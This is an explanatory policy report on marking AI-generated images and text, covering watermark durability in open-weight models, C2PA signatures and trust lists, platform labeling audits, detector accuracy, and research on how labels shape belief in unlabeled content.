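Compression does almost no harm to the mark, which makes sense because quantization and pruning are designed to preserve the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on broad web text does the most damage. The tests allow a 5 percent false-positive rate, which would mean wrongly flagging 50 of every 1,000 human-written posts, so even the 22 percent that remains overstates what a platform could use.

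The math rows look better partly because the researchers tested the fine-tuned models on news text. When they tested on math problems, the marks were significantly weaker. A mark weakens fastest in the subject the user trained the model for, which is also where the user is most likely to use the model.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, give a formula for the loss. Let *d* be the amount by which the watermark raises or lowers each token's score, and *r* the amount by which the user's modification does so. The average evidence that one token contributes then changes by approximately

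Cov(*d*, *r*),

the covariance of the two over the tokens that the marked model would write. If the modification tends to lower the tokens that the watermark raised, the covariance is negative and evidence drains away. A modification that is unrelated to the watermark has little effect, even if it is large enough to notice in other ways. Training on ordinary text is not unrelated, because a watermark is a departure from ordinary word frequencies and the training pulls the model back toward them.

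The formula predicted the direction and rough size of the loss when two 7-billion-parameter models carrying the OpenStamp mark were fine-tuned. After quantization to 8 bits or 30 percent pruning, the detector caught between 85.6 and 94.8 percent of passages. After 500 steps of LoRA training on web text, it caught 28.8 percent from one model and 11.6 percent from the other. The passages were 64 tokens long, which may be why compression reduced detection more here than in the tests by Bakshi and colleagues, who used 200 tokens and found no loss.

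Bakshi and colleagues also tried instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into one that answers requests. Their mark remained detectable in every news-style passage afterward, but in only 70 percent of answers to instructions. Developers who publish a raw model should expect others to tune it this way, and few people will use the tuned model to write news-style passages.

Merging has received the most attention of the problems that developers could train against. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. They tested watermarks on Llama 3.1 8B, holding false positives to 1 percent. Fine-tuning alone cut detection from about 98 percent to 15 to 25 percent on the subject of the new training and 28 to 40 percent on other subjects. Detection of the GaussMark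 watermark fell from about 89 percent to 34 percent when the marked model was merged in equal parts with the unmarked original.

Their remedy is to make a temporary blend of the marked model and the original at each training step, and train the marked model so that the blend also writes marked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection over ordinary distillation by 25 percentage points on average and 51 at most. When users merge two fine-tuned descendants of the marked model, the result carries a stronger mark than either parent, so merging restores part of what fine-tuning removed. Models that are fine-tuned but not merged don't recover the mark this way.

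Training on more text also makes a mark more likely to survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a mark into GPT-2, a small, old model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 63 percent of passages at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 47 percent for the standard recipe. That is a modest gain for more than 200 times as much text, and they doubt that the method is practical for large models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists durable watermarks as an unsolved problem, since a mark subtle enough to preserve quality is also easier to lose.

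Image models have had less testing of this kind. Users most often customize one by merging in a style LoRA, a small ready-made add-on that makes the model draw in a particular style. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) reports a built-in watermark whose two detection measures both stayed above 90 percent with up to four of these add-ons merged in. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) tested a watermark trained into the decoder. After edits to the pictures, a detector recovered 94 percent of its bits on average, against 95 percent for the separate watermarker that the decoder learned from. That test edited only the pictures, so it doesn't show how well the watermark survives if a user trains the model further.

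### What the makers of open models ship

The watermarks that researchers have found in practice among image models are added to the finished file. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) checked image generators for an invisible watermark from a free software library that the popular open models of Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. It found the watermark in six systems whose providers had not disclosed any. It did not find it in many other systems built on the same companies' models, and some generators marked only part of their output.

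One would expect that pattern if the mark depends on software that each downstream company can include or leave out. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues had already named the open-source Stable Diffusion as a case where users could easily drop the mark. The survey predates the EU's marking duty, which took effect in August 2026, so makers may have changed their defaults since.

Indirect evidence suggests that developers release open language models without watermarks. The researchers above who tested text watermarks on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all added the marks themselves and treated the published versions as the unmarked baseline. Bakshi and colleagues say they released their code and watermarked copies to encourage developers to watermark models before release, which suggests that this was not already common practice. Companies that watermark text at scale, with tools such as SynthID,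 add the marks during sampling on their own servers.

### What "technically feasible" can mean

Marking laws require marks to be robust as far as is "technically feasible", and for open-weight models what is feasible depends on what the mark has to withstand.

Developers can already make the published copy of a model mark its output, and for many of them this takes little computing. Stable Signature takes a minute of computing. Distilling a text mark into an 8-billion-parameter model took Scharff and colleagues about four hours on four graphics processors, and their merge-resistant version took about six hours on eight. The main drawbacks are some loss of text quality and the need to run a detector for as long as people use the model. A mark that survives compression is also feasible.

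Developers cannot now promise that a text model's marking will survive ordinary fine-tuning, and they cannot feasibly add marking to an older model once its unmarked weights are public. For both images and text, they cannot make a mark that nobody with the weights can remove. California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" therefore sets a demanding but imaginable standard if it means removing a mark from a finished picture, but an impossible one if it means removing the marking from a downloaded model.

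A developer could promise that detection will work up to a stated amount of change to the model. Shekhar and colleagues show that if a modification shifts the model's token scores by no more than a set amount, the chance of missing a marked text stays below a calculable limit. But the developer rarely sees the modified copies, so it cannot tell which ones have shifted by more than that amount. A regulator could more easily require the developer to apply a fixed set of common modifications, like those Gloaguen and colleagues used, and publish how much of the output the detector still recognizes after each.

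Whether marking is feasible also depends on who runs the model. The EU's code of practice lets a company rely on marking built into someone else's model, though the company remains responsible for the result, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Fine-tuning the model may erase that marking without the company noticing. The company can test for this if the original developer offers a detector. If the mark is gone, the company can add a new one during sampling or to the finished file, because it controls both steps on its own servers. When a private user fine-tunes the same model at home, nobody else can test for the mark or replace it.

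## Who can obtain a trusted signature

Authenticity credentials don't depend on what users do to a downloaded model, but many people who make genuine material cannot produce a signature that a verifier will trust.

### From the shutter to the trust list

Suppose the bystander at the protest had owned a phone that signs its photographs. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the phone and the verifier go through these steps:

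1. The camera software writes statements about the picture, called assertions. In the specification's example they include details of the camera and a thumbnail of the image.
2. The software hashes the file and records the hash as another assertion.
3. The software lists the assertions in a document called the claim, signs the claim with a private key, and embeds the whole package in the file. It can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed date.
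4. After checking the hashes and the signature, the verifier traces the signer's certificate back to the company that issued it and looks for that company on the trust list.

To protect privacy, the specification lets software leave some metadata out of the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the location. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph, and a C2PA-approved verifier displayed the false location without a warning. They were also able to replace the date on a signed picture because the signed data do not refer to the timestamp.

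What a viewer sees depends mostly on whether the issuer is on the trust list. If it is, C2PA recommends a small icon showing that valid credentials are present, with the signer and date at the next level of detail. C2PA's public Verify tool shows the certificate owner's name and the time of signing, according to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that publishes open-source C2PA tools. If the tool does not recognize the issuer, it shows a message that the issuer is unrecognized.

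In the July 2026 essay *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, the engineer Goedecke describes checking a picture forged by Neal Krawetz, a coauthor of the security study. The verifier reported a signature from an untrusted issuer. A hobbyist who signs genuine photographs with a homemade certificate would get the same result.

A photograph with no signature shows no icon and looks ordinary. An honest amateur who signs a photograph could therefore make it look less trustworthy than if they had left it unsigned.

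### Getting a certificate

A trusted certificate identifies the product that signed the file, such as a camera app or an image generator, rather than the photographer. Product makers apply for certificates, and everyone else needs to own or rent a product whose maker has one.

The requirements for a trusted signature became stricter in 2026. Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any issuer and ask for a place on an interim trust list. The simplest and cheapest kind was usually an ordinary certificate for signing email, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. C2PA froze the interim list on January 1, 2026. New certificates are now fully trusted only if they come from an issuer on the official list, and those issuers may serve only products that have passed C2PA's conformance program. Verifiers may still honor the old list but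 don't have to, so one tool can trust an older signature that another does not.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant to the program signs a legal agreement with C2PA and documents the product's security, including how it creates and stores keys and resists abuse. The product then qualifies for one of two assurance levels, and the issuer writes a level into the certificate.

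Accounts differ on how thoroughly C2PA checks that applicants meet its requirements. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk on the program, reports that applicants in the first phase simply asserted that they met the requirements, because audits would have delayed the launch. Golaszewski and colleagues, who studied an early version, found that C2PA certified products without a technical review. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026), from DigiCert, which sells C2PA certificates, describes a technical and security evaluation and compares it to product certification. The paperwork is easier for a company with lawyers and security staff than for a volunteer project. If Golaszewski and colleagues' finding still holds, the paperwork also gives the public little assurance about the products C2PA approves.

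C2PA charges no license fee for the standard, and issuers set the price of certificates, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The issuer SSL.com began giving away a basic certificate in mid-2026. Grove writes in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that the company did this because only enterprises can fully take part if certificates cost as much as an enterprise contract. The product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, lists one certificate at the lower assurance level, valid for a year, with 2,500 timestamps a year, while Grove puts the timestamp allowance at 10,000.

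A credential without a timestamp stops being valid when the certificate expires. An outlet limited to 2,500 timestamps a year can timestamp about seven pictures a day.

Grove hopes the free certificate will reach a developer building a capture tool in a spare room, but SSL.com reserves device certificates, which let individual phones and cameras sign, for its enterprise customers. The free certificate better suits a service that signs everything on its own server. Applicants must also have passed the conformance program, and SSL.com checks the organization's identity before issuing a certificate.

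Goedecke counted 26 certificates on the official trust list in July 2026. They belong to issuers, including Google, DigiCert and SSL.com. Each issuer can certify many products, so the number of parties that can sign is not limited to 26.

### Keeping the key secret

A signature is reliable only if nobody except the key's owner can use the key. The operator of an online image generator can easily meet this condition because it signs every picture on its own servers and customers never handle the key.

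A photo editor on a home computer is much harder to secure. Young and colleagues explain that a security chip can stop the computer's owner from copying the key, but does little to stop another program on the same machine from using it to sign a false statement. To prevent this, developers would have to run parts of the editor in a sealed area of the processor, accept input only from approved programs and sensors, and bar statements that users type in themselves.

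Open-source software makes the difficulty worse because anyone may change the program and rebuild it. A key in the published source code is public. A key included only in the official release is unavailable to people who compile their own copy, and an attacker can still look for it in the release. Contributors to darktable, an open-source photo editor, discussed these options in the forum thread *Would Content Authenticity Initiative be something for darktable?*. One contributor expected that only official versions could sign, that self-compiled copies would count as "tainted", and that the project would need infrastructure like that used to distribute signed Linux kernels. The contributor suggested a fallback in which users sign the original file and its editing history with their own keys. This would show that nobody altered the result later but would not tie the picture to a camera.

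Open-source programs can check credentials without these difficulties because checking requires no secret key. They can also create credentials with free tools, but verifiers will report those credentials as intact and their signer as unknown.

A project can keep its signing key secret by storing it on a server to which every copy of the program sends its files. Because the server has only the information that the user's copy of the program reports about a picture, its signature can show that it received a certain file on a certain day, but not that a camera took the picture.

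Phones offer a better solution. Young and colleagues note that Android and iOS shield apps from other apps and from the phone's owner, and can report to an outside server whether an app is running unmodified. On Android, the report includes the app's name and the certificates its developer signed it with, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). An issuer can use this to accept a project's official app and refuse altered copies. Publishing the source code doesn't expose the signing key, because the phone creates the key in protected hardware. But anyone who modifies the app and installs that version loses the trusted signature.

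PCs have no equally practical protection, and people who run open-weight image models at home often use one. They can honestly mark their pictures with an intact C2PA record, but it will come from an unknown signer. This matters legally because the EU's code of practice asks AI providers that join it to include digitally signed metadata, and IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria.

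Trusted signatures are easier to obtain for AI output from large online services than for photographs, which come from millions of devices in their owners' hands.

### A revoked certificate

In its first attempt at a signing camera, Nikon released software on August 27, 2025 that let its Z6 III sign photographs. It aimed the service mainly at media organizations and creators. On September 4, the company confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered.

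Horshack later used the flaw to sign a picture he had generated of a pug flying an airplane. He converted the picture into Nikon's raw file format and got the camera to sign it through its multiple-exposure mode. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated one, so this was a more serious failure than a camera signing a photo of a screen.

Nikon suspended the service and emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the credentials on pictures customers had already taken could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest users lost their credentials along with the forger. A newsroom that treated every picture without a valid credential as suspect would have had to doubt its own photographers' genuine work.

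Verification tools kept accepting the signatures. PetaPixel found that the tools did not check for revocation by default, although the code to do so existed. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's verifier still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid. Another approved verifier reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

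C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate may reveal which picture someone is looking at. C2PA's rules also forbid downloadable lists of revoked certificates, but Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists would protect privacy better because a verifier can search them without contacting the issuer.

Legitimate signatures can also stop passing verification over time. The same researchers show an image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's secretary of state that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

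### Phones that sign by default

Most witnesses record events on whatever phone they have. In July 2026 the Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photographs by default, according to Goedecke, and iPhones did not sign them. A software update may not bring older phones up to the higher assurance level, which requires particular chips. Nikon supports signing on only some of its cameras, requires users to register with its online service, and warns that signing may not be available in some countries.

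Google designed the Pixel feature to address the fear that signing exposes the photographer. Lynch and Hanna, who work on it, say that it requires no user account and that the issuer verifies that the phone and the app are genuine without learning who owns them. The phone uses each key for only one picture, so nobody can compare keys to link an anonymous photograph to one posted under a real name. A protected clock lets the phone date its pictures offline, as long as the phone has stayed on. Young and colleagues consider this kind of secure offline capture especially important in places with interrupted internet access.

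This answers much of the objection that signing must identify the signer, but only for people who own the phone and run a version of Android that Google has certified. It also does not remove the rest of the record. C2PA software normally preserves the earlier record when someone edits a file, so a witness who blurs a face may still pass on a thumbnail that shows it. World Privacy Forum, a research nonprofit, notes that C2PA's documentation lists loss of control over personal information among the possible harms.

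Google wants to classify media by whether they have verifiable proof of how they were made, rather than by whether they are AI-generated. Nearly everything that witnesses film today lacks such proof, so it would be grouped with unmarked fakes.

### Signing at publication

A newsroom that cannot replace its cameras can sign pictures when it publishes them. Shanley describes a DigiCert service that lets a customer upload a file, choose a role such as publisher or editor, and receive a signed copy. DigiCert handles the keys and the conformance requirements, so a small outlet can skip most of the work that keeps volunteer projects from obtaining trusted signatures. SSL.com sells a similar service, and its customers include Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster.

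The core standard does not name people or organizations, so the trusted certificate identifies DigiCert's service. To add its own name, the outlet needs a second credential under an extension to the standard. IPTC has a trust list of verified news publishers for this purpose.

A publisher's signature shows that the outlet vouches for the picture and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It is weaker evidence about the moment of capture, and SSL.com advises customers to sign at capture or creation where they can. It may still be the best option for witness footage, because the newsroom can question the witness, keep the name private, and put its own reputation behind the result. Witnesses who post directly to social media, or whose footage no newsroom uses, get no benefit.

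Small social networks also have trouble getting a trusted signature. *C2PA For Social Media* (2025) describes tens of thousands of independent servers run by cooperatives, university departments or groups of friends, none of which would qualify for a list of news publishers. It proposes that each server sign with the certificate it already uses to encrypt its web traffic, at no extra cost. C2PA limits its trust list to certificates made specifically for signing content claims, so a verifier that uses only that list would report the server as an unknown signer. A platform could still accept the server's web address as identification, roughly as readers already do when they judge a small website.

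## How much AI content arrives marked

A mark helps viewers only if it reaches them. Some AI-generated pictures leave the generator without one, and a platform may discard or ignore the marks on the rest. Detectors catch only some of the pictures whose marks are missing or ignored.

### Marks at the source

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) measured the first loss in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, the same survey that found undisclosed watermarks in six systems. They chose 50 image generators from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store and from the most popular models and demonstrations on Hugging Face. They asked each for a neutral picture of "A PhD student" and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the image files for metadata and watermarks and read each system's documentation and code.

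Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38 percent, added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. The share depended heavily on who ran the model:

| Type of system | Systems that added a mark |
|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 8 of 10 |
| Service calling another company's model | 6 of 15 |
| Open models and demonstrations on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| App that does not disclose its model | 3 of 15 |

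The Hugging Face row is the closest to a measure of open-weight models. The researchers ran five of the most downloaded ones through the site's image tool and found no mark on any output. Three of the five were versions of Stable Diffusion, yet Stability AI's website, DreamStudio, watermarked its pictures. The rows don't separate open from closed models cleanly, because DreamStudio counts as a company running its own model and several services in the second row also use open models.

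The 38 percent is a share of systems, so an obscure app counts as much as ChatGPT. The large services mostly marked their output and probably make far more pictures, so the share of pictures that were marked was probably higher. But the survey leaves out people who run models at home, whose pictures would lower that share. The researchers could test for only two watermarking methods, so they may have missed others.

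Many of the marks were fragile. Only eight of the 19 systems used an invisible watermark, and the other 11 relied on metadata. Nine systems put a visible label on the picture, and five of those let users remove it, sometimes for a fee.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organization WITNESS published a test of 13 large AI providers ten days after marking duties took effect in the EU and California on August 2, 2026. Seven providers appeared to have no public tool for checking whether their systems had made a file. Without such a tool, a company's secret watermark doesn't help journalists or rival platforms. Of the other six providers' tools, only one recognized every test image from its own company's generator. Some of the tools were new. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, lists Meta and TikTok among the companies that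 introduced detectors in the preceding months (EBU 2026).

### What platforms keep and show

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reports a test of one clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora. The reporters confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the clip, with the notice "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open. One clip is not enough to estimate a rate, but the same result on eight platforms suggests that removing credentials from video was normal practice.

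The same month, Indicator published a larger audit, for which it put 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest labeled the highest share, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its in-app tool.

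When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105.

Much of the remaining loss came from incompatible formats. Meta records AI generation in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put it in signed C2PA records that follow different versions of the standard. According to IPTC, whose vocabulary all three companies use, Instagram appeared to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the C2PA record. LinkedIn therefore detected everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, which would give it a score of about two thirds if each company supplied a third of the files. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's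 more complex C2PA records.

Files also lose marks through ordinary handling before they reach a platform. Indicator found that saving a video to a laptop and uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata, and The Decoder found that a Sora clip could lose its credentials depending on how the user saved it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms use the data internally but don't display it.

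Some platforms now ask uploaders to label AI content that arrives unmarked. Instagram, for example, is putting more of the responsibility on creators, Hutchinson (2026) reported on December 2 in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. X is instead testing software that detects and tags AI posts, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

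Evidence from advertising suggests that few companies will disclose AI use voluntarily. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by the company Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI flagged the files with its own detector, so some of the 3,379 may not be AI-generated. One file in 11 was flagged, which implies about 37,000 files in all. A false-positive rate of 1 percent would therefore account for only about 340 of the flagged files, and disclosure among the rest would still be close to zero.

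### Detectors on unmarked images

Images that circulate with false claims are harder to detect than the undisguised files behind Microsoft's 95 percent estimate. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors, including ten conventional image classifiers. On average, these ten caught 28 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the photographs. Averaged equally over the two groups, their accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

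All ten classifiers did worse than their average across eight existing benchmarks. One fell from 95 percent to 61. General-purpose AI models that can examine pictures did better than the classifiers, catching 52 percent of the AI images and wrongly flagging 6 percent of the photographs. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent. These models also used clues outside the picture, and they caught fewer AI images when the researchers cropped away the surrounding post, with its captions and visible watermarks. They may also have seen some of the images in training.

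Yu and colleagues included only images with a documented origin, many of which had already misled people. A platform's detector would probably do better on typical uploads, but a rule meant to stop deception has to work on images like these.

The decoder in most current image generators leaves faint traces in its pictures, and *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested detectors that look for them. A picture that has already been through a decoder changes very little when software compresses it and decodes it again with the same decoder, while a genuine photograph changes more. With the generator's exact decoder, a test based on this difference caught 94 to 100 percent of the images from four Stable Diffusion versions, at a 5 percent false-positive rate. With a nearly identical version of the decoder, it caught 7 to 42 percent. People constantly publish modified versions of open models, so a detector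 built around one version may miss images from the next.

Pandey also trained detectors on these traces. A single resizing and recompression, or a mild blur, cut the share of fakes the detectors caught by 19 to 27 percentage points. Social media platforms routinely resize and compress uploads, so they may erase evidence that their detectors need.

Pandey's work also helps explain why laboratory scores mislead. In Chameleon, a widely used benchmark, every genuine image is 500 pixels wide but only one of the 11,170 generated images is, so a program could score almost perfectly by measuring width alone.

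Partly edited photographs are even harder to detect. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports good results when AI has replaced more than half of a picture and weaker ones when it has replaced less than a fifth. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found that the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90 percent to about 55 percent when everything outside the edited area matched the original photograph. The detectors had mostly been recognizing the slight changes that editing software makes across the whole picture, rather than the new content.

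Small edits can change a picture's meaning. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 20 pairs of original and edited pictures. In one pair, AI had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph, and the edited version was submitted as evidence that someone had cleared a fire hazard. No detector both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors accepted both pictures as genuine.

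Text detectors do better on unmodified output. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which covers 1,992 passages ranging from news to restaurant reviews, reports that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in 2026 and also found them nearly flawless on plain AI text. According to The Decoder, up to one text in five went undetected when the AI imitated a particular author.

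### Whose genuine work gets flagged

An average false-positive rate can hide a severe bias against some people. In the best-known example, a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that SQ Magazine summarizes, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are several generations old, so the figure doesn't show how biased today's products are.

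Picture quality may matter in a similar way for photographs. Pandey found that detectors wrongly flagged 13 to 40 percent of degraded genuine photographs unless their training data included deliberately blurred ones. People with old phones or weak connections are more likely to post such pictures. Yu and colleagues chose genuine photographs whose origin could be proved by photographer credits, editorial records or archive entries, so their results may underestimate how often detectors wrongly flag a bystander's phone picture. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reports that Chinese platforms that rely on detectors label some genuine content as AI-generated and miss some AI-generated content.

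### Reversal attacks

So far the losses have mostly been accidental, but Young and colleagues at Microsoft also studied deliberate attempts to reverse the signals, which they call reversal attacks. The trivial AI edit described earlier makes a genuine photograph look AI-made, and the stolen certificate makes a generated picture look genuine. An attacker can also exploit a detector by generating a near copy of a genuine photograph, getting the detector to correctly flag the copy as AI-made, and presenting that result as proof that the original is fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against such a claim.

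Default suspicion would make reversal easier. If viewers distrust every picture without a credential, an attacker can discredit a signed photograph just by circulating a copy without the signature.

Young and colleagues' main advice is to link the signals. They imagined a file that its maker has signed, watermarked and fingerprinted on a secure server, and listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get after errors or attacks. Twenty of them justify high confidence, and all 20 take one of two routes:

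1. The signed record is still attached, the signer is on the trust list, and the hash in the record matches the file.
2. The record is gone, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

Both cases depend on the hash. A watermark alone can show that a file is related to a known original, but not whether somebody has changed the picture since. The researchers would therefore show the public only high-confidence results by default, and reserve weaker ones, such as fingerprint matches, for investigators who know how these tools fail. They would use detectors last, on content that no other method has identified, and advise giving trusted partners limited access so that attackers can't practice against the detectors.

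Following this advice leads to fewer misleading labels but also fewer labels overall. When a platform compresses a picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the recorded one, so even a watermark that survives the upload would not meet the standard for public display. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms attach new records when they transform files. They expect most files to yield no provenance result until C2PA is more common.

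### An illustration from generator to viewer

Multiplying the measured shares gives a rough idea of the total loss. Suppose people generate 1,000 pictures and post them all on social media. The shares are the 38 percent from the survey of generators, the 33 percent from Indicator's first audit and the 28 percent that conventional classifiers caught in WildAIGC-Bench.

| Step | Pictures |
|---|---|
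| Generated | 1,000 |
| Marked by the generator | 380 |
| Labeled by the platform because of the mark | 124 |
| Reaching viewers without such a label | 876 |
| Caught by a detector among those 876 | 242 |
| Reaching viewers with no warning | 634 |

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for a real feed. The shares come from different samples and dates, and the audit already included some files without readable marks, so multiplying its result by the generators' share counts part of the loss twice. Detectors would probably catch a larger share of ordinary pictures than they caught in WildAIGC-Bench. With the 80 percent marking rate of companies that run their own models and LinkedIn's 67 percent from March 2026, 464 pictures instead of 876 would reach viewers unlabeled before any detector ran.

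The detector also checks genuine pictures. If a fifth of the feed is synthetic, as in the earlier examples, there are 4,000 genuine pictures alongside the 1,000 generated ones. At the classifiers' average error rate, 464 genuine pictures get a false warning, almost twice the number of fakes caught. At Gemini's rates, the detector would catch 526 fakes and give 63 false warnings, if a platform could afford to run such a model on every upload.

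### What a rule can infer from a missing mark

In the same feed, 4,000 of the 4,876 pictures that viewers see without a label are genuine. An unlabeled picture has an 18 percent chance of being synthetic, barely below the 20 percent chance for any picture in the feed. A rule against unlabeled pictures would restrict more than four genuine ones for every synthetic one. With the better marking and labeling rates, the chance that an unlabeled picture is synthetic falls to about 10 percent, so the rule would become less accurate as the marking system improved.

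A regulator who finds an unmarked fake in a feed also can't tell from the file alone who is at fault. The generator may never have added a mark, the user may have lost it by saving the file, or the platform may have discarded it. Testing each party directly gives better evidence. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked generators with a couple of prompts each, and Indicator checked platforms by uploading files whose origin it knew.

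Tests like these also point to the easiest fixes. IPTC recommends that generators write both metadata formats, and if Meta had done so, LinkedIn could have recognized its files too. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that developers build marking into the models themselves, because a handful of companies supply the models behind most of the services they examined. For open models, this would work only if the marks survive the changes users make.

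## How people judge content that has no label

Most AI-generated content reaches viewers without a label, and so does nearly all genuine content. How much a viewer should doubt an unlabeled file depends on what share of each kind is labeled, but viewers seldom know those shares and have to guess. Researchers study these guesses with online experiments. One group sees a set of posts, some of them labeled, and a control group sees the same posts with no labels. If the first group rates its unlabeled posts differently than the control group rates those same posts, the labels on the other posts caused the difference.

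### Warnings on some headlines, belief in the rest

The best-known result concerns fact-checks. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half true and half false. For one group, six of the twelve false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. Participants rated accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0–1.

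The notice lowered the average rating of the headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating of headlines without the notice rose, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This rise is called the implied truth effect. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing notice meant, 21.5 percent answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

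A second experiment, with 1,568 people who said they would share political content, used a stronger warning. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines and told participants that unstamped headlines were either true or unchecked. Participants said they would consider sharing 16.1 percent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 percent of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8 percent of false headlines in the control group. For true headlines, the figure was 44.5 percent, compared with 40.9 percent in the control group.

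People had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more, because 16 of the 20 that each participant saw were true, compared with half of the headlines overall. The extra trust did harm only when people also gave it to the four false ones.

A platform that tags only a few false headlines could therefore make people believe false headlines more on average. In the first experiment, the warning lowered belief in tagged headlines about three times as much as its absence raised belief in untagged ones, so average belief would rise if the platform tagged fewer than about a quarter of false headlines. The threshold for sharing, based on the second experiment, is about a third. Both calculations assume that the effects stay the same size as the share of tagged headlines falls, but Pennycook and colleagues expect the implied truth effect to shrink if people think that most headlines go unchecked.

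### The same test with AI labels

An AI label describes how an item was made, not whether its message is true. Such labels could still lead people to think that unlabeled items are genuine, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports an April 2025 experiment with 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

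Both labels lowered belief in the labeled images by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Belief in unlabeled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearer for genuine photographs than for unlabeled AI images, where it was too small to distinguish from zero, but the experiment was too small to establish whether the two differed.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result on a larger scale. In its two experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labeling only some of the AI images made the unlabeled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with true claims.

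Confusing origin with truth also makes people more likely to believe ordinary misinformation. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts that combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. Those who saw AI labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they more often believed false claims with real photographs and more often rejected true claims with AI images. Overall, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a standard measure of that ability, where 0 means guessing, the control group scored 0.47 and the groups with labels scored 0.41.

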